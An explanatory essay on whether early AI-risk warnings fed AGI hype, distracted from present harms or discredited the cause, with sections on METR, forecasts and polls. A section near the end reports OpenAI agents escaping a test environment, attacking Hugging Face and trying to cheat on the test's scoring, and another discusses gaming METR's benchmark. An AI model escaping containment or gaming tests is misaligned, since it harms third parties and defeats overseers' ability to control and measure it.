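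METR's staff time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, gives a horizon of about an hour for the best systems at the time, a figure that had been doubling roughly every seven months. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 METR's figure for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, which is about the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure.

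People often misread these figures. A researcher who co-wrote the original study explained in METR (2026) that the horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Critics fear that METR has given companies an especially dangerous target. Systems place higher on its graph if they can complete longer tasks without help, and many of the tasks resemble the work of building AI, so companies that compete for the highest point will be competing to automate their own research. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR has published descriptions of its tasks, and that only 14 of them fall in an important range of task lengths spanning a few hours. Most of those 14 are cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems. A company could raise its score by buying similar tasks and training on them, or could raise it inadvertently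 by training those skills for other reasons.

Training of that kind might teach the system only to pass METR's tasks, in which case its score would mislead the public but AI would not have advanced much. If the training instead made the system better at machine learning in general, the graph would be more accurate and the critics would have more reason for their fear.

A METR researcher, speaking only for himself, has replied that companies already believed AI could soon help to build better AI, while the public did not, so the graph was news mainly to the public. He said that if it were mainly driving investment, companies would be asking METR how to make their systems more independent, customers would be choosing products by time horizon, and company plans would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by a certain date, but he saw none of this. METR had also kept many tasks private, published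 no leaderboard, and avoided marking the companies in different colours on the graph. An employee of a leading AI company agreed that ordinary customers neither know nor care about such results, and said that his company's interest in automating AI research had nothing to do with METR.

An employee has a reason to play down outside influence, and a graph could help a company raise money without appearing in its plans. But the timing supports METR. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of many benchmarks began growing faster in April 2024. METR first published its graph in March 2025, so the graph cannot have started that acceleration, though it might have helped sustain it.

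METR could publish less often, seek less publicity or use a cruder test. The researcher thought none of these worthwhile at present. That seems right as long as the companies can run similar tests in private, because holding back would then keep little from them and leave the public and governments less informed.

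## Did warnings about AI feed the hype about AGI?

METR's defenders can argue that the public learned more from its graph than the companies did. Early warnings about AGI are harder to defend in that way, because they began when few companies or investors took the idea seriously. A warning that AGI could destroy the world also implies that people may be able to build it and that it would be enormously powerful, so some listeners decide to build it first rather than join those trying to stop it.

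Critics blame warnings about AI for hype, meaning exaggerated claims about what AI can do or how soon. They argue that the warnings drew founders and investors to AGI, that companies use talk of danger to advertise their products, and that this talk distracts from the harms AI already causes. There is fairly good evidence that people who warned about AGI brought in a few important founders and backers while the field was small. The evidence that companies profit from talk of danger is mostly circumstantial. The best experiments so far provide little evidence that such talk makes the public care less about present harms.

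### What Altman said about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduced the post, Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get money when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

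Altman is a good witness to the founding of OpenAI because he took part in it. He had no such role at DeepMind, but other writers support his account of it. Alton's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. It repeats the remark about OpenAI too, but with Altman as its only source.

Altman's reasons may also overlap. His conversations with Thiel about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI, so Yudkowsky may have mattered to OpenAI mainly because he had helped DeepMind.

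Smoking Robot read the post as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been publicly blaming people like Altman for the coming end of humanity. The post was probably not meant as a careful historical judgement. Saying that Yudkowsky has done the most to hasten AGI is an effective jab because he dreads it. Taken literally, the claim would rank him above the inventors of the transformer and the team that trained GPT-3, which is hard to believe.

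It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky's warnings or his earlier optimism had this effect. Hagey says he at first advocated speeding up "the singularity", the moment when machines smarter than people transform the world. The Singularity Institute turned to "friendly AI" later. Some of the people he interested in AGI may have adopted his original enthusiasm and ignored his change of mind.

Letters or emails from the time could show whether a warning led a founder with no previous AGI plans to pursue it. Most of the public evidence is later recollections. Musk's is the most useful because he has said he helped start OpenAI because he feared Google's AI, and a warning would produce that fear. But he could have got the fear from many people or developed it on his own.

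When the field was tiny, even a few new researchers could have mattered. Suppose a warning persuades 100 talented people that AGI is coming, and ten of them decide to build it. Those ten would enlarge a field of 50 people by a fifth, but a field of 50,000 by only 0.02%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same message could have been dangerous in 2010 and nearly harmless in 2023.

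### Did investors follow the warnings or the results?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial arguing that "doomsday" talk about AI encourages investment and fuels a race between nations. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused both the investment and much of the later alarm. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the paper's explanation fits the dates well.

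OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with little fanfare. Altman's announcement, republished by the programmer Simon Willison, called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release", and didn't mention any danger to humanity. The most famous warnings came months later. The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development, and in a one-sentence statement in May 2023, scientists and chief executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

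Swoboda and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk has increased investment. They looked at the boom, and the case for an effect is much stronger for the years before it. The table lists the largest sums mentioned so far alongside what investors or donors had seen when they committed the money.

| Year | Money | What the backers had seen | Backers worried about AI risk? |
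|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind for $500 million | The Toronto result of 2012 and DeepMind's own early work | Not the main motive |
| 2015 | Donors pledge $1 billion to OpenAI | Nothing yet from OpenAI | Musk was |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | GPT-2 | Not the main motive |
| 2021 | Anthropic's first round, $124 million | The founders' work on GPT-3 | Tallinn, who led it, was |
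| 2022 | FTX invests $500 million in Anthropic | No product | Bankman-Fried was |
| 2023 | Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI | ChatGPT | A few |

People who worried about AI tended to invest before there was a product, while ordinary companies usually waited for a technical result. Anthropic's first round and FTX's investment together equal only 2.5% of what investors put into generative AI in 2023. So the warnings could explain some of the early money, which a laboratory's survival might have depended on, but they explain very little of the total.

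Revenue cannot explain much of the early investment either. In 2023 ChatGPT was still new, and its success gave investors a reason to expect large sales, but few AI companies had made them yet. By 2026 investors could judge a company like Anthropic by its customers and did not need warnings to know that AI was important.

### The argument about criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that does not work as advertised, describes it as criticism that depends on and feeds the hype about the technology it attacks.

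One example is emotion AI, software that its makers claim can read people's feelings. A critic who warns that governments will use it to manipulate whole populations has accepted the makers' claim that it works. The more ordinary danger is that it works badly and an employer rejects an applicant because of its mistake. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation until campaigners drew attention to the harms emotion AI was actually causing.

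Other critics apply similar reasoning to AGI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, argued in June 2023 that the people calling AI an existential threat had often put large sums into AI companies. She called the threat a diversion and asked why anyone should trust people who had switched so quickly from praising AI to warning about it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a related case that year in a *Scientific American* essay, which urged readers to focus on real harm "over the end-of-humanity hype". On this view, chief executives who say their products might end the world are also implying that those products are powerful enough to do their customers' office work.

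The usual reply is that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky's institute sells no AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Academics, politicians and charity workers signed the statement on extinction alongside the executives.

That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but criti-hype can also be sincere, and a company can benefit from an honest professor's warning as easily as from its own. It also isn't always obvious who has a financial interest. Tallinn was warning about AGI long before Anthropic existed, and he now has most of his fortune in the company.

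Swoboda and colleagues add that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because danger may well make an AI system sound more useful but doesn't make cigarettes more appealing. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. They suggest that a company that wanted to advertise danger would be unlikely to silence the people describing it. But a company could easily want to do both, since a chief executive's remarks about future superintelligence are far less damaging than an employee's report about a product already on sale.

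Better evidence would be a marketing plan that called for talk of extinction, or proof that customers and investors paid more after hearing it. Neither seems to have become public. Showing that a company issued a frightening warning and then raised money would not be enough, because an impressive new model would give it reasons to do both.

AGI hype also has sources unrelated to warnings. In January 2025, a rumour spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Altman tried to calm people down. A company that depended on hype might have let the rumour spread, although companies also have reason to avoid promising more than they can deliver.

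Vinsel's complaint extends beyond people who fear AGI. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticised progressive academics for studying fashionable new technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, instead of those already hurting people. By that standard, a scholar who writes about bias in an unreleased chatbot may be as guilty of criti-hype as one who writes about extinction.

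The argument also depends on the claim that AI's power is exaggerated. That was easier to believe in 2021, before one system solved nearly all of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. A person who predicted very capable systems and was roughly right was not spreading hype about their abilities, even if companies found the prediction convenient. Results like the one on FrontierMath do not show, however, that AI will escape human control.

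### Do warnings of extinction distract people from present harms?

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

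Participants in the treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

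Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading none. An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

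| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

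The correction was necessary because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, tests at the usual 5% level would be expected to produce three or four false positives.

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In Study 1, it also made them slightly more worried about present harms. Every group in Study 3 rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

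Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, about 5% of the length of the scale, supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it, but half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American. The headlines might affect British readers differently, which an experiment in Britain alone could help check. People in Study 2 also thought present harms more likely after reading about extinction, which could have offset some of the fall, although that rise could easily be chance.

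Gilardi and Hoes have interpreted this cautiously. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concluded less cautiously that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

The experiments are limited evidence because they measured opinions straight after people had read a few headlines, and participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. Newspaper editors have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so they may have to neglect one danger to deal with another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open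 whether it happens in institutions, funding and regulation. The review contrasts their work with that of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey taken before and after a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, but it covers a different question, how people's views of existential risk changed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran more relevant tests of messages with 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, and that people grow more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction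 are that weak, they are unlikely to distract people from these other harms.

Experts also still seem to worry about present harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by only 26.8%. Concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities followed, each picked by 21% to 24%. The five-year limit would have discouraged some experts from choosing more distant dangers.

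On institutions, Swoboda and colleagues point out that public interest in AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. That is reassuring, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without competition from existential risk. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar newspapers, funders or legislatures that took up existential risk at different times, and see whether their work on other harms then fell behind.

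### What journalists wrote about

News coverage can at least show how much space the press has given existential risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles on the harms of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could mention several kinds of harm.

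| Kind of harm | Share of the articles |
|---|---|
| Social, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Psychological, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Journalists wrote about social harms seven times as often as existential ones. Articles about existential harms make up less than 3% of the nearly 43,000 articles on AI that Allaham and colleagues collected, since most of the rest described no harm. These figures are approximate because a model sorted the articles. When Allaham and colleagues checked it against 1,060 summaries that people had sorted, it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category.

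The totals are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has taken over the news. A critic could still point out that extinction received almost four times as much coverage as AI's use of energy and water, which is already happening. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles, found a similar pattern after ChatGPT appeared. Articles on short-term risks increased most, those on long-term risks increased modestly, and most articles made no central argument about risk.

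In 2016, Karnofsky worried less about the number of articles than about whether they would be accurate and nuanced. He hoped to raise interest in the risks without making people see AI as "more threatening than positive". The bad coverage he saw was probably a small part of the total. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) reviews earlier studies, several of which found that news about AI up to 2018 was mostly positive, although one found that the tone was becoming more critical.

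The change after ChatGPT fits his worry better. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The average number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month. The share that used the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, or from about 50 articles a month to about 377. Phrases built on the word "warn" became three times as common in sentences about AI.

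Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger and sorted them by hand. They judged that 13% and 16% of the sentences from before ChatGPT described a broad or unspecified threat from AI, compared with 28% and 30.5% of those from afterwards. Much of the increased alarm concerned specific problems like fraud and cheating in exams, but journalists were also writing more often about "AI risks" without explaining what they were.

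So coverage did become less nuanced in the way Karnofsky feared. None of these studies checked the articles' claims against the facts, so it is unknown whether coverage also became less accurate. His hope about public opinion has held up reasonably well, at least among the Americans in Hoes and Gilardi's third study, who rated AI's benefits as more likely than existential harm.

ChatGPT caused most of the increase in coverage, and journalists would have written about its dangers without help from donors. But the early funders were connected to some of the vaguer alarm. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found and Musk had funded, published its letter calling for a pause. This was in the middle of the six months when Ryazanov and colleagues found that warnings multiplied. The letter gave reporters a dramatic demand to write about and famous signatories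 to quote. It probably made the coverage that spring more alarmed, though nobody has measured by how much.

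## Did early alarm discredit the cause?

The pause letter put its signatories' credibility at risk. No leading company paused, and nothing terrible happened in the six months that followed. People who remember several warnings like that may ignore a later one that deserves their attention. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that people might come to take the whole subject less seriously, though mainly because of poor research.

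Several early warnings turned out to be exaggerated or premature. But there is little sign that the cause lost public or official attention because of them, and events in 2026 have made some of them look better. The people behind the early warnings have since issued new ones that will soon be tested, so this conclusion could change quickly.

### What counts as a false alarm?

A warning is a false alarm if the harm does not occur at the time and in the way predicted, and would not have occurred even if everyone had ignored the warning. The second condition matters because people may act on a warning and prevent the harm. For example, engineers spent years fixing a date fault in old software before 1 January 2000, and the lack of widespread failures afterwards does not show that they were wrong to worry.

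People can also be right about a danger but expect it too soon. That is a smaller mistake, but repeating a prediction every year until it comes true doesn't show much skill.

Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to judge. Tallinn said in 2011 that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky said much the same about transformative AI in 2016. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, or transformative AI by 2036, that won't prove either forecast wrong, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten.

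Their listeners should still trust them slightly less. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. When a reliable forecaster says 10%, the true chance is 10%. When an alarmist says it, the true chance is 1%. If the event does not happen, the probability that the forecaster is reliable becomes

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 48%.

So if an event forecast at 10% doesn't happen, the listener's trust should fall by only two percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for higher forecasts, assuming that an alarmist always exaggerates the probability tenfold.

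| Chance the forecaster gave | Trust before | Trust if the event does not happen | Trust if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 91% |

If ten unrelated events were each given a 10% chance and none happened, trust would fall to 28%. Warnings about AI are rarely unrelated, because many rest on the same view of how fast AI will improve, so ten failed warnings may lower trust only as much as two or three unrelated ones would.

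A careful forecaster can lose an audience's trust without having made a mistake, because headlines tend to leave probabilities out. If the predicted event doesn't happen, someone who heard "10%" should lose two points of trust, but someone who remembers the forecast as a near certainty will lose 40.

Critics also fairly complain that a person who gives only low probabilities for distant events can hardly ever lose credibility. Forecasters can answer this by making many smaller predictions with dates and grading them in public.

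### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company said it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI was still running, and Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board.

TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'* lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and mass-produced abusive or fake content. It also mentions that GPT-2 repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water.

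OpenAI then published progressively larger versions, starting with one that had 124 million parameters, 8% of the full model's 1,558 million. By August it had released a version about half the full size, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the full model would follow within months unless research partners' findings or misuse of the half-size version changed the plan. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI thought both the staged release and the partnerships were worth repeating. OpenAI published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

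The delay probably did not prevent anything. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, and no wave of fake news followed. The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, but a mild one, because OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and had not said that disaster was likely.

As a warning about language models in general, it was partly right but early. Journalists were writing about fraud and cheating within months of ChatGPT's release. The fear of propaganda has proved less accurate. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got almost everything right, but lists a rise in AI-generated propaganda among the things that didn't happen.

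### What the pause letter claimed

In a letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, much more than Tallinn or Musk had given.

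The letter gave no date for a disaster, so it is hard to call it a false alarm just because the months that followed were quiet. It asked whether people should risk propaganda, mass unemployment and the loss of control of civilisation, and it proposed using the six-month pause to agree on safety rules. Still, such an urgent demand implied that waiting was dangerous, so readers could reasonably have expected something to go wrong soon.

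Musk signed the letter and started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. That probably hurt the letter's credibility more than the absence of a catastrophe did, because it gave people a reason to doubt that he meant it.

Three years later, the idea of slowing down had gained some surprising supporters. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's company) backed Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it.

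This support does not prove that the letter was right about 2023. The letter's defenders can argue that the rules it called for would have been very useful by 2026. But a pause in 2023 would have stopped companies at weaker systems, from which safety researchers could have learned little about the ones that now cause alarm, and a second pause might have been harder to win.

### Would open models help novices make biological weapons?

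Meta and some other companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. In 2023 researchers at MIT and SecureBio, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded, argued that publishing the weights of more capable future models would give many more people access to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. That July, Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee for Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights. He said that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

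Defenders of open release answered that the information was already in libraries and online, and that novices lack laboratory skill more than facts. They also feared that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI. Both sides were guessing about how much a chatbot helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and early studies mostly tested written plans.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous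 requests. The funders included Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biosecurity, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. People who had them did slightly better at four of the five tasks and completed more of the steps in most tasks, but most of those differences could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access increasingly believed they were missing out.

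Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. In the AI group, 27% would have been about 21 people, but only four succeeded. Their prediction that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely could still be right, because the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

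The trial is therefore good evidence against the idea that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn a typical novice into a capable virologist. Openly released models were mostly weaker than those chatbots, so the trial also counts against claims that open models were already giving novices a great deal of help. It does not refute warnings about later models or about people with more training, and Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used to estimate the worst case. The two to three years in Amodei's warning ended in July 2026, and no trial with that year's models has been published to show whether he was right.

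AI companies took the danger seriously. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their biological risk ratings because they could no longer rule out that their models would give serious help to someone making biological weapons.

### How well has *AI 2027* held up?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might start doing its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending, the AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s. Before the paper was published, Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that relies on donations.

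The title *AI 2027* made the forecast sound firmer than it was. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think AGI will probably come after 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another author, says the forecast's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

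In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with the first year of events. It found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on measures with numbers, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
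| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when OpenAI was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They had a reason to be generous when grading their own predictions, but they chose a fairly harsh method. Averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they averaged by category because nearly half the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important.

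*AI 2027* alarmed people because of what it said about misaligned AI, which the first year's results barely tested. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that, unlike a benchmark score or a company's revenue, a claim that a model is aligned can't really be checked until something goes wrong.

The forecasts also changed. The next table shows Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming.

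| Forecast made | Median date |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

Critics thought the first delay was significant. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a *Guardian* report, notes that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction. It also quotes Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk, as saying that many people had moved their estimates later as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

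The forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speedup in research from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

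That is a striking recovery for a forecast that many people had dismissed, but it depends heavily on one report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. The recovery is also a good reason to trust the authors' forecasting model less, although their forecast was too cautious this time. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%.

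Most other forecasters have also been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. AI experts expected too little, and the public and people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting expected even less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has long urged people to work on AI risk, so he has some interest in the result, but he judges his own forecasts to have been too slow.

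Open Philanthropy made the same mistake. In 2020, its researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. In a review quoted in another comment on the *AI 2027* grading, Scott Alexander found that she had predicted spending on AI well but had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about four and the second by more than 200. At least on the speed of progress, the largest funder of AI risk work gave too mild a warning.

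*My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's report makes the second prediction look doubtful, although human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic and much depends on what counts as "meaningfully" self-improving.

### The attack on Hugging Face

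The first prediction in that post already looked doubtful by July 2026. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

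People worried about AI risk had described this kind of behaviour for years. OpenAI's agents seem to have pursued a narrow goal by means nobody wanted, like the Pong program of 2017 that kept the ball in play endlessly, but this time they harmed another company.

The attack is also relevant to Karnofsky's old argument with Tallinn about tools and agents. Tallinn was right that companies would build AI that acts without waiting for a human.

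Some people called the incident a marketing stunt. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, made a better objection. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. His point about shutting them down is important, because the worst warnings are about systems that nobody can stop. His point about goals is weaker, because the early warnings were largely about systems that pursue the goals people give them too literally or too forcefully.

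So the attack confirmed a warning about how AI systems would behave, but the prediction that this behaviour will end in catastrophe remains untested. The attack should still raise trust in the people who gave the warning. If a worried forecaster would have given such an incident a 50% chance by 2026 and a sceptic 10%, a listener who had trusted them equally should now think the worried forecaster is five times as likely as the sceptic to have the better view.

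### Did people stop listening?

Polls show little sign that early alarm discredited the cause. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, after ChatGPT and the pause letter, and was still 50% in June 2025. If a failed alarm had made people relax, concern should have fallen over those two quiet years.

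But Pew's question covers jobs, privacy and much else, so a person can worry about AI and still ignore anyone who predicts extinction. The polls show that the public stayed concerned about AI, which is weaker evidence that the people who issued the warnings kept their credibility.

Some readers lost interest when dates slipped. In *The Good News*, Twyman describes reading *AI 2027* with "existential dread" and feeling better once the team's forecasts moved past 2030. *AI 2040*, which the same team published in July 2026, is a plan for delaying superintelligence through an international agreement, but Twyman took its title to mean that the forecast had moved by thirteen years. Four months later the team expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027. Twyman is only one reader, but a title with a year in it is easy to misread this way.

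Funders did not withdraw either. Epoch AI, for example, has received most of its listed grant money since April 2024. The largest sudden loss of money for AI risk work came when FTX collapsed in November 2022, which had nothing to do with failed warnings.

Official attention to AI safety has risen and fallen. Britain held an international summit on the subject in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That month the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Three months later he appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview, according to Antena 3. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Politicians had other reasons for losing interest in AI safety in 2025. A committee can invite a witness it does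 not believe, but legislators seldom give time to someone they regard as discredited.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the argument over old forecasts matters much less than what happens next. That is sensible advice for people who can judge the evidence directly, but most voters and politicians cannot, so they have to decide whom to trust partly by who was right before.

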